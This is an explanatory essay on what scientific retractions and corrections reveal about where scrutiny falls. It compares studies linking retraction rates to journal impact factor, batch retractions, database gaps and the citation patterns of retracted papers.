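# Where scrutiny falls in science, as shown by retractions and corrections

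## What retractions and corrections record

A retraction is a scientific journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. Journals retract papers for fraud and for honest mistakes, such as a contaminated sample. Retractions are rare. Journals retracted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, and the retracted share of any single year's articles stays below 0.22%, according to a 2026 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, relayed in UA.News' *National Academies call for faster corrections or retractions of scientific papers*. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) puts the share for 2021 at 0.12%.

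Researchers count retractions because few other public signs show that a piece of science went wrong. A retraction exists only where somebody found a problem, so the count does not measure how much bad work a journal or a field produces. A paper with invented data that nobody examined has the same clean record as a sound one. This limitation matters most when interpreting the concentration of retractions in prestigious journals and among heavily cited papers, which some studies report and others do not find. Even where the pattern is real, the counts alone do not show what causes it.

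### Retractions, corrections and expressions of concern

Many journals take their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. In its 2019 guidelines, COPE asked that a retraction notice link to the article, identify who is retracting it and give the reason. A retraction is usually inappropriate if the main findings still hold and a correction would be enough.

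Journals retract papers for a variety of reasons. Grieneisen and Zhang (2012), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, collected 4,449 publications retracted between 1928 and 2011 and sorted them by the reasons in the notices. Alleged publishing misconduct, such as plagiarism or printing the same work twice, accounted for 47%, doubtful data or interpretations for 42%, and alleged research misconduct, chiefly fabrication and falsification, for 20%. The shares overlap because some notices gave several reasons. A few papers were retracted because of a publisher's mistake, such as running an article in the wrong journal. Grieneisen and Zhang concluded that most retracted articles do not contain flawed data, since a paper retracted for plagiarism, for example, can still be accurate.

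A correction, or erratum, fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged. The National Academies had to correct their own report on corrections in this way, and paused its release because some references gave the wrong first names for authors (*Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026). They checked every citation, found that the errors did not affect the references' relevance, and rescheduled the release for five days after the original date.

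An expression of concern is a notice that alerts readers to a possible problem with a paper while the facts remain unsettled. COPE's *Expressions of Concern* describes these notices as relatively new and rare, with practice differing considerably between journals. Under guidance that COPE issued in 2025, an expression of concern can lead to a retraction, a correction or no change, and it can stand permanently if the doubt is never resolved, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains. A journal that has publicly flagged a paper for years may therefore still have no recorded retractions.

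In most of this research, a "prestigious" journal is one with a high impact factor, which is the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. The analytics company Clarivate publishes the figures, and the standard version counts articles from the two preceding years. For example, if a journal's 400 articles from 2021 and 2022 drew 4,000 citations in 2023, its impact factor for 2023 is 10. In *Retracted publications in medical journals*, Sebo used this number to pick the top 15 journals in each of nine medical specialties, reasoning that such journals are widely read. It is reasonable to infer readership from citations, but less safe to infer scrutiny, meaning reading that could reveal a flaw, because a scientist can cite a paper after glancing at its abstract.

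### From a flaw to a notice

Suppose a paper about a cancer drug prints the same microscope image twice, labeled as two different experiments. That is a flaw, meaning an error or misconduct serious enough to call for a correction or retraction, even if nobody has noticed it. At this point, the flaw does not appear in the public record.

Next, someone has to notice the problem. A thousand people may download the paper without comparing the two panels. Sometimes the authors notice first. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) lists a group who realized that a fungus had contaminated their experiments, retracted the study and redid it.

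Whoever notices a flaw must then report it. Many readers presumably do nothing, or only warn a colleague. Reporting can be risky for people who do it regularly. One headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) concerns a computing society that pulled works for "citation falsification" months after a sleuth's conviction for defamation. A flaw's detection probability is the chance that someone notices it and reports it.

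The journal now has to investigate. Editors may ask the authors for their original images, or wait for the authors' university to look into the case. A finding by another institution does not end the journal's investigation. When a Japanese national institute concluded that a former researcher had fabricated and falsified figures in seven papers, two publishers were still investigating the articles, according to a news item alongside Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?*

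Finally, the journal may or may not act. Retraction Watch reported that a BMJ Group journal retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns. During those nine years, any study comparing retraction rates would have counted it among the papers with no known problems.

A journal's retraction rate is roughly the share of its papers that have a flaw, times the probability that a flaw is detected, times the share of reports that end in retraction. Readers can therefore infer little about any one of these factors from the rate alone.

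| Journal | Flawed papers per 1,000 | Detection probability | Reports that end in retraction | Retractions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary journal | 20 | 15% | one in three | 1 |
| Prominent journal, more flaws | 60 | 15% | one in three | 3 |
| Prominent journal, more scrutiny | 20 | 45% | one in three | 3 |
| Prominent journal, readier to act | 20 | 15% | all | 3 |

The last three rows list rival explanations for high retraction rates in prominent journals. The first is that the papers are worse. Top journals reward striking positive results, which may tempt authors to cut corners or publish a fluke. Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, mentions modeling work in which such incentives make the literature less trustworthy. The second is that the papers are no worse than others, but more people read them closely and try to build on them. The third is that prominent journals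 are more likely to act on complaints, perhaps because they have more staff to investigate them or more reputation to lose by ignoring them.

A high retraction rate can have several causes at once. If a prominent journal had about 44% more flaws, a 44% higher chance of those flaws being detected and a 44% greater readiness to retract, its retraction rate would also be about triple the ordinary one. Someone who sees only the retraction rate can't tell whether all three factors rose or just one tripled, or which one.

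The total time from publication to retraction can be measured, but it includes both the wait before anyone complains, which suggests thin scrutiny if it is long, and the time a slow journal may add afterwards. Knowing when the journal first learned of the problem might help separate the two. But journals rarely disclose that date, so no data exist on how long they take to respond, according to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news report on the National Academies' findings.

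### Who does the checking

An editor chooses reviewers for a manuscript before publication, but nobody assigns people to check it afterward. The people who do check published papers have different reasons for doing so.

Ordinary readers and rival laboratories find some of the problems. A group that wants to extend a result will often try to repeat it first, and may find that it cannot. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney, came across several suspect articles that promoted the same gene in different cancers and had strikingly similar structures, though they supposedly came from unrelated teams. She now investigates the cancer literature, Bradford reports. Volunteers known as sleuths also look for duplicated images or copied text in papers they may have no professional stake in.

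Publishers do some checking of their own. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), on the blog of the publisher MDPI, describes guidelines under which editors and publishers may use generative AI during peer review to screen for signs of misconduct. After publication, publishers have mostly waited for complaints. COPE advises journals to respond to complaints promptly but does not recommend that they look for problems themselves. According to 文, the National Academies' committee now wants journals to do so, for example by auditing a whole journal or monitoring the sites where critics post.

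Software changes what a checker can find. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of the website Retraction Watch, which reports on retractions, told Bradford that fraud has become easier to spot because more papers are online and there are better tools for comparing images and text. He compares the rise in retractions to the effect of cancer screening. A disease that doctors diagnose only in its late stages looks much rarer than it is, and once screening begins, the count rises even if the disease has not become more common.

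Fabricated references show how many flaws can go unnoticed until someone checks for them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a Columbia University team found them in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The 2026 rate, about 0.36%, is higher than the share of any year's articles retracted for all reasons combined, though the two figures measure different things because not every false reference warrants a retraction.

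Some errors can be found without software, but only if someone has a reason to check. Sebo gives the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia* 119 retractions and a rate of 249 per 1,000 publications. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a total of fewer than 500 publications, which is implausibly few for a journal founded in the 1980s. The most likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, since a rate of 24.9 per 1,000 would imply about 4,800 publications and would fit the totals Sebo gives for the specialty.

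No one assigns the work of checking published papers, so where scrutiny falls depends on many people's separate decisions about what to read, doubt and report. Scrutiny could favor famous papers, which more people have reason to build on. It could equally favor whatever is easy to test by machine, or other papers by an author whom someone has already caught.

### Where the counts come from

Most studies draw on a handful of databases, each with its own gaps. The best known, the Retraction Watch Database, passed 66,000 retractions in the summer of 2026, according to Retraction Watch. Its staff use automated searches, check by hand and invite readers to report missing retractions, so obscure notices may be more likely to be missed than notorious ones. Some entries are corrections, expressions of concern or papers that a journal has since reinstated, so a study that counts every entry will overstate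 the number of retractions.

PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, and Web of Science, Clarivate's index of journals across all fields, both tag retracted papers. They depend on information from publishers, and Sebo notes that the tags are inconsistent and sometimes late. This can bias comparisons between journals. If large publishers with prominent journals submit more accurate records than small publishers do, their retractions will be easier to find, and their journals will seem to retract more. Sebo searched all three databases and merged the results, which gave 878 retracted publications in 131 journals. In a random sample of 99 records, only two were not true retractions. This suggests that few records were wrongly listed as retractions, but the sample cannot reveal retractions that all three databases missed. Sebo also cautions that accuracy may be worse in journals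 of lower impact.

Earlier studies had relied on PubMed alone, and the largest covered 871 retracted papers. Grieneisen and Zhang searched 42 sources because many retracted articles are outside medicine or in journals missing from the big indexes. One regional index included many retracted papers from Southeast Asian medical journals that appeared in no other source. Inspec, a large engineering database, neither listed retraction notices nor marked retracted articles in any way that they could detect, so an engineering journal with no retractions in Inspec may have had dozens. About 18% of the notices they gathered gave no reason, so nobody can sort those retractions into error or misconduct.

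Calculating a retraction rate also requires a count of all the papers published, which researchers take from different sources. Sebo used PubMed's count of publications for each journal, while Grieneisen and Zhang compared retractions with the records in Web of Science. RetractBASE, an open Spanish database of retracted work, gets its papers' bibliographic details from OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly works. If OpenAlex lists an article under the wrong journal or omits it, the error carries over into any rate that researchers calculate from its data.

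Databases also differ in what they count. RetractBASE's *2025 insights* reports more than 130,000 records, nearly twice the Retraction Watch figure, but it counts a retracted article and its notice separately. For 2025 it lists 6,844 retraction notices but only 1,473 retracted articles, perhaps because it files each article under the year it was published. Recent years look better than they are in every database because journals will eventually retract many more papers from those years.

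In a batch retraction, a publisher withdraws many papers at once after investigating a journal, an author or a paper mill (a business that produces and sells fabricated or low-quality papers). *Heliyon* retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 the year before, according to RetractBASE. Two little-known Hindawi journals have each retracted more than a thousand. COPE's chair told Retraction Watch that mass retractions sometimes include authors who had no part in the fraud, so some of the papers in a batch may be sound. Including such batches can lead a study to find retractions concentrated in obscure journals when it would otherwise have found the reverse, without any difference in how carefully anyone read the papers.

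## Retraction rates across journals

The claim that prestigious journals retract more of their papers owes much to a short editorial by Ferric Fang, editor-in-chief of *Infection and Immunity*, and Arturo Casadevall, editor-in-chief of *mBio*. In 2011, *Infection and Immunity* retracted six articles from Naoki Mori's laboratory at the University of the Ryukyus in Japan. This led the two editors to look into retractions more widely, according to The Scientist's *Q&A* with Fang. Their editorial, *Retracted science and the retraction index* (Fang and Casadevall, 2011), reported that retraction rates differ between journals and rise with impact factor, a correlation it called strong.

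### The retraction index

Fang and Casadevall compared 17 journals. The journals' impact factors ranged from 2.00 to 53.484, according to *Retracted science and retracted index* (2011), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). Six were well-known journals with a broad readership: *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *PNAS*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the rest specialized in microbiology, immunology and infectious disease, close to the two editors' own field.

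A journal's retraction index is the number of retractions from 2001 to 2010 for every 1,000 papers with abstracts that PubMed lists for those years. The rate is given per 1,000 papers only to make the numbers easier to read, turning a scale of 0 to 0.004 into one of 0 to 4.

For 1980 to 2011, Grieneisen and Zhang reported 23 retracted articles among *Cell*'s 14,718 records, which gives it an index of 1.56 retractions per 1,000 records. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had 18 among 54,555, an index of 0.33, although its impact factor was higher than *Cell*'s.

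The second figure also shows how much the index depends on which items the denominator includes. Grieneisen and Zhang's totals include letters and other short items, whereas Fang and Casadevall counted only papers with abstracts. If two-thirds of the *New England Journal*'s records had no abstract, leaving them out would triple its index to about 1. Leaving them out is defensible, since few people would consider retracting a news item, but it raises the index most for journals that print a lot of such material, including the big general journals.

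The two editors, Fang and Casadevall, suggested two explanations for the link in a later paper with the consultant Grant Steen, *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (2012). One is that articles in high-impact journals receive more scrutiny and that cutting-edge research is more uncertain to begin with. The other is that the rewards for publishing in a prestigious journal may tempt scientists to work too hastily or to cheat. The Scientist's *Retractions Symptom of Flawed System* reports that Fang and Casadevall feared the correlation was a symptom of an increasingly "winner take all" mentality in science.

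Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, criticized the index on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. He pointed out that the 17 journals were a convenience sample, not chosen at random or by a fixed rule, and that nearly all were well known. The sample left out a crystallography journal with an impact factor of 0.41 that had retracted 105 papers published between 2006 and 2010. Anderson thought including it would probably have badly distorted the analysis.

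If the original 17 journals had ranked in the same order by impact factor and by the index, their rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, would be 1. Adding an eighteenth journal with the lowest impact factor and the highest index would reduce it to 0.68. That is a large drop from omitting one journal, but a clear correlation would remain. The greater concern is how many other journals like it were missing from the sample.

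The crystallography journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, also had an unusual record. Grieneisen and Zhang found 123 retracted articles among its 31,152 records, an index of 3.9, and attributed most of them to two Chinese chemists, H. Zhong and T. Liu. The two had 72 retractions between them across all journals. Subtracting all 72 from the journal's total would still leave an index of 1.6, about the same as *Cell*'s.

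A reader who commented on Anderson's post objected that retractions are not independent events, because a journal that catches an author cheating may go back through that author's other papers. Grieneisen and Zhang, for example, list 15 retracted articles for *Infection and Immunity*, so the six from Mori's laboratory that prompted the editorial would make up 40% of the journal's total. With so few retractions per journal, a correlation across 17 journals can depend on where a few people sent their manuscripts.

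Anderson also questioned the direction of the link, because scientists go on citing retracted papers and those citations count toward the journal's impact factor. But this effect is too small to matter much. A journal with a retraction index of 4 has retracted four papers in every thousand. Even if each drew ten times as many citations as an average paper, the four would raise the journal's average by less than 4%.

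The commenter's most useful suggestion, which differs from both of the editors' explanations, was that high-impact journals may be more rigorous at every stage, including the search for errors after publication. The journals to worry about would then be those with a low index, since a high one would reflect careful checking. He had dealt with less rigorous journals himself, having reported duplicate publications to journal editors who took no action.

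### Retractions sorted by cause

If scrutiny explains the link between retraction rates and impact factor, it should matter more for flaws that only a careful reader can find. Fang and colleagues provided some evidence on this when they classified all 2,047 retracted articles listed in PubMed as of May 3, 2012.

"Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications" (2012) supplemented retraction notices with news coverage, Retraction Watch and reports by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded research. These sources changed the apparent cause of 158 retractions. For example, one retraction was attributed in its notice to flaws in how the experiments were carried out and analyzed, which sounds like honest error, but a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabricated and falsified data. In the final classification,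 fraud or suspected fraud accounted for 43.4% of the retractions, error for 21.3%, duplicate publication for 14.2% and plagiarism for 9.8%. The rest had other or unknown causes.

These shares differ greatly from the 20% for research misconduct that Grieneisen and Zhang reported in the same year. Grieneisen and Zhang accepted the reasons given in retraction notices and covered every field of scholarship, while Fang and colleagues checked the reasons against other sources and covered only biomedicine.

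The link between journals' impact factors and their retraction counts depended on the cause of retraction. The table gives R², the proportion of the variation in those counts that impact factor accounts for statistically.

| Cause of retraction | Articles | Journals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud or suspected fraud | 889 | 324 | 0.087 |
| Error | 437 | 218 | 0.114 |
| Plagiarism or duplicate publication | 490 | 357 | 0.014 |

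The first two correlations were highly significant, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce them, but they were weak. Impact factor accounted for about a tenth of the variation in error and fraud, and almost none in plagiarism and duplication. Retractions for error were the most concentrated in a few leading journals. *Science*, *PNAS* and *Nature* together had 98 of the 437, and no other journal had more than seven. *Molecules and Cells*, with an impact factor of 1.99, had the most retractions for plagiarism and duplication.

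Later studies of single specialties partly agree. *Retractions in general and internal medicine in a high-profile scientific indexing database* (de Almeida, Catelani and colleagues, 2015) found 80 retractions with a known reason. Plagiarism or duplication was 3.9 times as likely to be the reason in low-impact journals as in high-impact ones, though with so few cases the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 7.8. *Retractions in Rheumatology*, which covers 381 articles, found that papers retracted for honest error came from higher-ranked journals than those retracted for misconduct, but the difference in median impact factor was small (3.3 versus 2.9). Its misconduct category also included fake peer review and duplication, so the comparison is weak evidence about fraud in particular.

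The contrast between causes fits the scrutiny explanation quite well. Software can match a copied text to its source even if few people have read either. A contaminated sample or an invented measurement is more likely to surface when another laboratory tries to build on the result, and laboratories build on *Science* papers more often than on obscure ones. But the same contrast would appear if journals received papers with different kinds of flaws. A plagiarist who wants to avoid attention has good reason to choose an obscure journal. A copied paper is also unlikely to look novel enough for *Nature*, while someone who invents data can make the result as exciting as the journal requires.

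Fang and colleagues doubted that scrutiny alone explained the differences in retraction rates. If it did, they reasoned, prominent journals should also retract bad papers much sooner. But they found only a modest link between a journal's prominence and faster retraction when the cause was fraud, and no link for the other causes.

The paper's correlations use the number of retractions, although its text refers to a retraction rate. A journal that publishes 5,000 papers a year will tend to retract more than one that publishes 100, whatever their quality. If high-impact journals are larger on average, some of the correlation is due to size alone.

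### Samples that show a weak link or none

Two studies from 2020 are often contrasted with these findings. Nagella and Madhugiri (2020), in *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics*, found no significant correlation between retraction index and impact factor across 96 clinical journals. Sharma (2020), in *Patterns of retractions from 1981-2020*, examined 12,231 records that Web of Science labels as retractions or retracted publications, and concluded that the number of retractions does not depend on impact factor.

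| Study | Journals compared | Years | Measure | Link with impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Casadevall | 17, most of them well known | 2001–2010 | Rate | Strong |
| Fang and colleagues | Biomedical journals with retractions | To May 2012 | Count | Weak for fraud and error, very slight for plagiarism |
| Nagella and Madhugiri | 96 clinical journals in three groups | 2010–2020 | Rate | Not significant |
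| Nagella and Madhugiri | The same 96 | 2010–2020 | Count | Moderate |
| Sharma | Journals with at least 20 retractions | 1981–2020 | Count | Not significant |

Some studies find a link and others do not, whether they use counts or rates, so the choice of measure cannot by itself explain the disagreement. How each study chose its journals explains more of it.

Sharma's null result is the easier one to explain. She compared only journals with at least 20 retractions, so a small journal that had retracted five of its 1,000 papers would be left out, while a huge one that had retracted 20 of 100,000 would be included. Selecting journals by their number of retractions, the quantity under study, removes most of the variation that a correlation needs. The journals at the top of her list are mainly large ones, such as the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, with 334 records, and *PLOS ONE*, with 306.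 The list also gives *Cancer Research* an impact factor of 91.3, probably another misplaced decimal point, since Fang and colleagues had listed the journal at 8.16. Because the analysis left out publication totals, it cannot show whether prestigious journals retract a larger share of their papers.

Nagella and Madhugiri did calculate rates, so their result deserves more weight. They grouped their journals into 32 anesthesiology titles, 23 neurosurgery titles and 41 high-impact clinical titles. The rank correlations between index and impact factor were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.22, respectively. All three are positive, and the groups are too small to rule out a moderate link. With 41 journals, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5.

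A link would also be hard to see within these groups. The 41 high-impact journals all came from the top 200 in Clarivate's rankings, so the comparison was between very prominent journals and extremely prominent ones. Fang and Casadevall's sample, by contrast, ranged from *Microbial Pathogenesis* to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Similarly, if height hardly predicted scoring among professional basketball players, that would not show that height is unimportant in basketball.

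The denominator may have contributed too. Nagella and Madhugiri counted everything that PubMed lists for a journal, with or without an abstract. The *BMJ*, which publishes a lot of news and comment, had two retractions among 29,792 items and an index of 0.07, one of the lowest in the group. Counting only research papers would raise the index considerably.

In neurosurgery, the main obstacle was the scarcity of retractions. Twelve of the 23 journals had exactly one, so their indexes differ only because some published more papers than others. Among these, *Neuro-Chirurgie* scored 1.42 and the *European Spine Journal* 0.20. When Nagella and Madhugiri used regression instead of rank correlation, impact factor did predict the index in neurosurgery. This may be due to *Neuro-Oncology*, which had both the highest impact factor, 10.2, and the highest index, 4.3. How far an extreme case lies from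 the rest affects a regression, but a rank correlation uses only its rank.

In anesthesiology, by contrast, very few people accounted for many of the retractions, and the journals' high indexes mostly reflect where two prolific fraudsters, Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt, chose to publish. Fujii wrote 34 of the 39 papers that the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* retracted, and Boldt wrote the other five. Without their papers, the journal's index would have been zero instead of 17.4, and the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology*'s would have been 6.7 instead of 17.7.

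Sebo's study of 131 leading medical journals confirms that retraction rates differ widely by specialty. Anesthesiology journals had retracted 7.0 papers per 1,000 and dermatology journals 0.6, although every journal in both groups ranked among the top 15 in its specialty. All eleven authors with 20 or more retractions were anesthetists. Mixing specialties in one study can therefore create or hide a correlation between impact factor and retraction rate, depending on how many anesthesiology journals are included and how high their impact factors are.

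Sebo did not test whether retraction rates are linked to impact factor, and a correlation calculated only among the top journals in his sample would miss any difference between them and other journals. His results still allow a rough comparison within one specialty. The 15 leading journals in general and internal medicine had retracted 1.03 papers per 1,000. His team had earlier found a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 across 117 journals in general internal medicine with an impact factor above 2. The two studies covered different years, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than threefold, but the comparison suggests that top medical journals retract a larger share of their papers than is typical in their field.

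Grieneisen and Zhang had the broadest early sample, with retractions in 1,796 journals. Of the 92 research journals with an impact factor of at least 9, 59 had retracted something. Retractions are therefore common among high-impact journals, although large journals would be likely to have at least one anyway. The highest rates in the survey belonged to obscure journals with unusual histories. *Gene Expression Patterns* had retracted 5.6% of its articles because its publisher had accidentally printed an entire issue of another journal under its name. *Hearing Research* had 16 retractions, 12 of them for articles put online by mistake. These errors had nothing to do with the quality of the research or how closely anyone read it.

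The period studied also matters. In de Almeida and colleagues' data on general medicine, low-impact journals made their first retraction in 1992 and their next in 2004, while high-impact journals retracted papers throughout. The low-impact journals probably published papers worth retracting in those twelve years but missed the flaws or did nothing about them. De Almeida and colleagues observed that the excess of retractions in high-impact journals seemed to be leveling off in the later years of their study. Fang and Casadevall's data cover 2001 to 2010, when the gap may still have been wide.

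### Batch retractions

In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), Steen, Casadevall and Fang wrote that the barriers to retracting a paper seemed to have fallen. They thought the overall retraction rate might decline once editors had worked through a glut of bad papers. Instead, retractions rose to a record of more than 10,000 in 2023, the year of the mass retractions at Hindawi, an open-access publisher.

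A few batch retractions can reverse a comparison between journals. In a hypothetical group of 100 journals, ten prominent ones each retract 2 papers per 1,000 and 90 obscure ones each retract 0.5. If two of the obscure journals then discover that a paper mill has infiltrated them and retract 100 of every 1,000 papers they have published, the average rate for obscure journals rises to 2.7 per 1,000, above that of the prominent ones. The median for obscure journals stays at 0.5 because the other 88 have not changed. Whether obscure journals appear to retract more than prominent ones therefore depends on whether a researcher reports averages or medians.

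Venturini and colleagues measured how far retractions have concentrated in this way. They analyzed 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021, about 31,000 of them since retracted, using OpenAlex, which takes its retraction records from Retraction Watch. They grouped papers by year of publication and calculated the share of each year's papers that had been retracted. This avoids a weakness of the retraction index, which can divide retractions of old papers by the number of new ones.

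They found that the share had grown exponentially. In their model, the share of papers retracted from year *t* is

i(t) = i₀ × e^(g(t − t₀)),

where i₀ is the share in the starting year t₀ and g is the growth rate. The time it takes to double is ln 2 divided by g. Their estimate was 5.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 6.0, which corresponds to growth of about 13% a year. Over the whole period, that amounts to roughly a 36-fold increase. The share of authors with a retracted paper doubled at almost the same pace, every 5.7 years.

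As retractions multiplied, they became much less evenly spread between publishers. Venturini and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every publisher has the same number of retractions and approaches 1 if one publisher has them all. The coefficient rose from 0.45 to 0.90 over the three decades. Two or three publishers accounted for half of the retractions of papers published in 2021. Most large publishers had retraction rates below ten times the overall rate for that year, but Hindawi was a notable exception.

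Venturini and colleagues compared publishers, not individual journals, so their results don't bear directly on impact factor. But when two or three companies account for half the retractions, a correlation across recent journals would depend heavily on which journals those companies own and how thoroughly they searched them. Some publishers with prestigious titles went against the trend. The retraction rate was flat or falling at Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature*, and at Oxford University Press, while it doubled every 4.4 years at Taylor & Francis. Prominent journals may therefore have lost their lead in retractions without retracting fewer papers.

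Venturini and colleagues could not determine how much of the growth came from more misconduct and how much from better detection. They saw a sign of better detection in the median wait between publication and retraction, which fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for those of the past decade. Part of that fall occurs because their records ended in October 2025, so a paper from 2021 had less than five years to be retracted, while one from 1992 had up to 33. They also saw signs of a sudden acceleration from 2019 to 2021. If that came from a temporary shock, such as a wave of paper-mill products, the steady doubling they describe may not continue.

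### The limits of comparing journals

A batch retraction shows why a journal's retraction rate is a poor guide to how carefully people read the journal. Once an investigation begins, someone checks papers that might otherwise have gone unexamined for decades, and the rate soars because of where investigators chose to look. The same happens on a smaller scale when editors go through a single author's work. Fang and colleagues found that 38 research groups, each with at least five retractions, accounted for 44% of all retractions for fraud. Many of those papers may have come under scrutiny because of a paper the same author had published in another journal.

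Sampling more journals would give a more precise estimate of the correlation between retraction rate and impact factor, but it would not show how much of the correlation is due to more flaws, more scrutiny or a greater readiness to retract. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has used these correlations to argue that prestigious journals publish less reliable research, but that conclusion needs evidence about the papers themselves.

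A journal's average doesn't show which of its papers were retracted. A few heavily cited articles can account for much of an impact factor, and the retracted papers may be among them or among those that hardly anyone cited. Researchers have to compare individual papers to find out.

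## Citations, authors and delay in retracted papers

Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, compared individual papers in biomedicine. They started with 677 retractions from 1972 to 2006 in MEDLINE, the largest part of PubMed. As controls they took the unretracted articles published immediately before and after each one in the same journal, as Clancy explains in *Does Science Self-Correct?*

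Neighboring articles have the same editors and impact factor, so if retracted papers differ from their neighbors, the journal's prestige can't explain the difference, and the editors' general willingness to retract is unlikely to. An editor might still act more readily on a conspicuous paper than on an obscure one. But comparing retracted papers with their neighbors removes much of what makes correlations between journals hard to interpret.

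### Early citations

Retracted papers were more likely than their neighbors to have been cited often in their first year, and Furman and colleagues concluded that attention is a key predictor of retraction. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who reviewed the study on The Scholarly Kitchen, lists several explanations the researchers considered. Scientists at top universities tend to receive both more early citations and closer scrutiny, and their universities may push harder to have a false paper withdrawn. A dubious paper may also attract citations because people are already arguing about it.

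Citations from the first year are a better test than total citations because retraction lowers the total. Furman and colleagues estimated that annual citations fall by 65% after a retraction, relative to the controls. Suppose a paper draws 15 citations a year, its journal retracts it after two years, and it then draws 5.25 a year. After ten years it has 72 citations, while a sound neighboring paper with a steady 10 a year has 100. Someone comparing totals would conclude that the retracted paper had attracted less attention, although it attracted 50% more before the retraction.

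The distortion also varies by paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction than other papers do, so citation totals understate prominence most for the most prominent papers. News coverage may have the opposite effect. In *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that yearly citations rose after retraction for papers often in the news, perhaps because some authors cited them as cautionary examples. They compared retracted papers with other retracted papers, whereas Furman and colleagues compared retracted papers with sound ones, so the two results don't contradict each other.

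The explanation for an apparent conflict with another study supports the finding about early attention. A reader of Davis's review pointed out that Neale and colleagues, using almost the same retractions, had found no significant drop in citations compared with controls. Furman replied that Neale's team had counted citations in the years after retraction, while his own had measured the change from before retraction. Retracted papers started out with more citations than the controls, so they could fall steeply and still end up at about the same level.

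First-year citations aren't a perfect measure either. Journals retracted nearly 15% of the papers in the year they were published, so some of their early citations may have come after the notice or from critics. More importantly, a striking result attracts citations quickly whether or not it is true. If authors who invent or exaggerate data get more striking results than honest authors, their papers will be cited more and retracted more, even if people read every paper in the journal equally closely. The study therefore gives good evidence that attention precedes retraction, but weaker evidence that attention exposes the flaw.

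Davis writes that Furman and colleagues saw no bias by location or institution, but also that retracted papers were more likely than the controls to come from top US universities. The researchers call the system "democratic" because an author's prominence had no systematic effect on retraction. Davis does not explain how to reconcile these results.

They could all be true. A top university employs many scientists who are not prominent, so an excess of retracted papers from such universities need not mean an excess from prominent authors. The excess might also disappear in a statistical model that accounts for early citations, if papers from top universities are retracted more often only because more people notice them. The university would still make a difference in that case, by bringing its papers more readers, but the model would count this as an effect of citations.

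### Retracted papers that nobody cited

The Hungarian researchers Péter Sasvári and Gergely Ferenc Lendvai reported very different results in *‘Wasted’ research and lost citations* (2025). They analyzed 35,514 retracted publications from 2001 to 2024 in Scopus, a large index run by the publisher Elsevier. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Low impact*, 35% of them had no citations, nine in ten had very few, and a small fraction had more than 100.

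The uncited share was higher in Sharma's study of retractions since 1981, at about 45% (55.2% of her records had at least one citation). Her records may include some retraction notices as well as retracted papers, which could have raised the uncited share because few people cite notices.

These percentages seem to contradict Furman and colleagues, but they answer a different question. They show what share of retracted papers nobody had cited. To find out whether uncited papers are more or less likely to be retracted than cited ones, one also has to know how common uncited papers are in the literature as a whole. If *u* is the share of all comparable papers that have no citations, then

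retraction rate of uncited papers ÷ retraction rate of cited papers = (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (u ÷ (1 − u)).

The table applies this to an imaginary literature of a million papers. Journals have retracted 1,000 of them, including 350 that nobody cited. The values of *u* are assumptions chosen to show the effect.

| Share of all papers with no citations | Retractions per 1,000 uncited papers | Retractions per 1,000 cited papers |
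|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 35% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.30 |

The same 35% can mean that uncited papers are retracted about twice as often as cited ones, equally often, or about half as often, depending on what share of all papers are uncited. The figure for highly cited papers is ambiguous in the same way. If 10% of retracted papers were well cited but only 5% of all papers were, a well-cited paper would have twice the average chance of retraction, even though nine in ten retracted papers were not well cited.

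A paper published in 2022 and retracted in 2023 had a year to gather citations before its notice appeared. Its citation count should therefore be compared with those of papers from the same field that had also been out for a year, rather than with an average for all of Scopus. Furman and colleagues used controls close to this for biomedicine. Sasvári and Lendvai covered every field, and a period that included the big batch retractions from little-known journals. Both studies could be right about the retractions they examined, and the link between citations and retraction may also have weakened since 2006.

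Sasvári and Lendvai remarked that low citation counts might at first glance suggest a healthy system, in which scientists quickly identify and sideline bad work, but that a few highly cited retracted papers continue to distort the literature. Showing that scientists sidelined a paper because it was bad requires evidence about timing, since a paper can be rarely cited from the start for reasons unrelated to its flaws. The influence of retracted work varies widely among the authors with the most retractions. The author with the most had 112 retracted papers averaging 11 citations each, or about 1,200 in total. The author ranked tenth had only 39, but they averaged 158 citations each, or about 6,200 in total.

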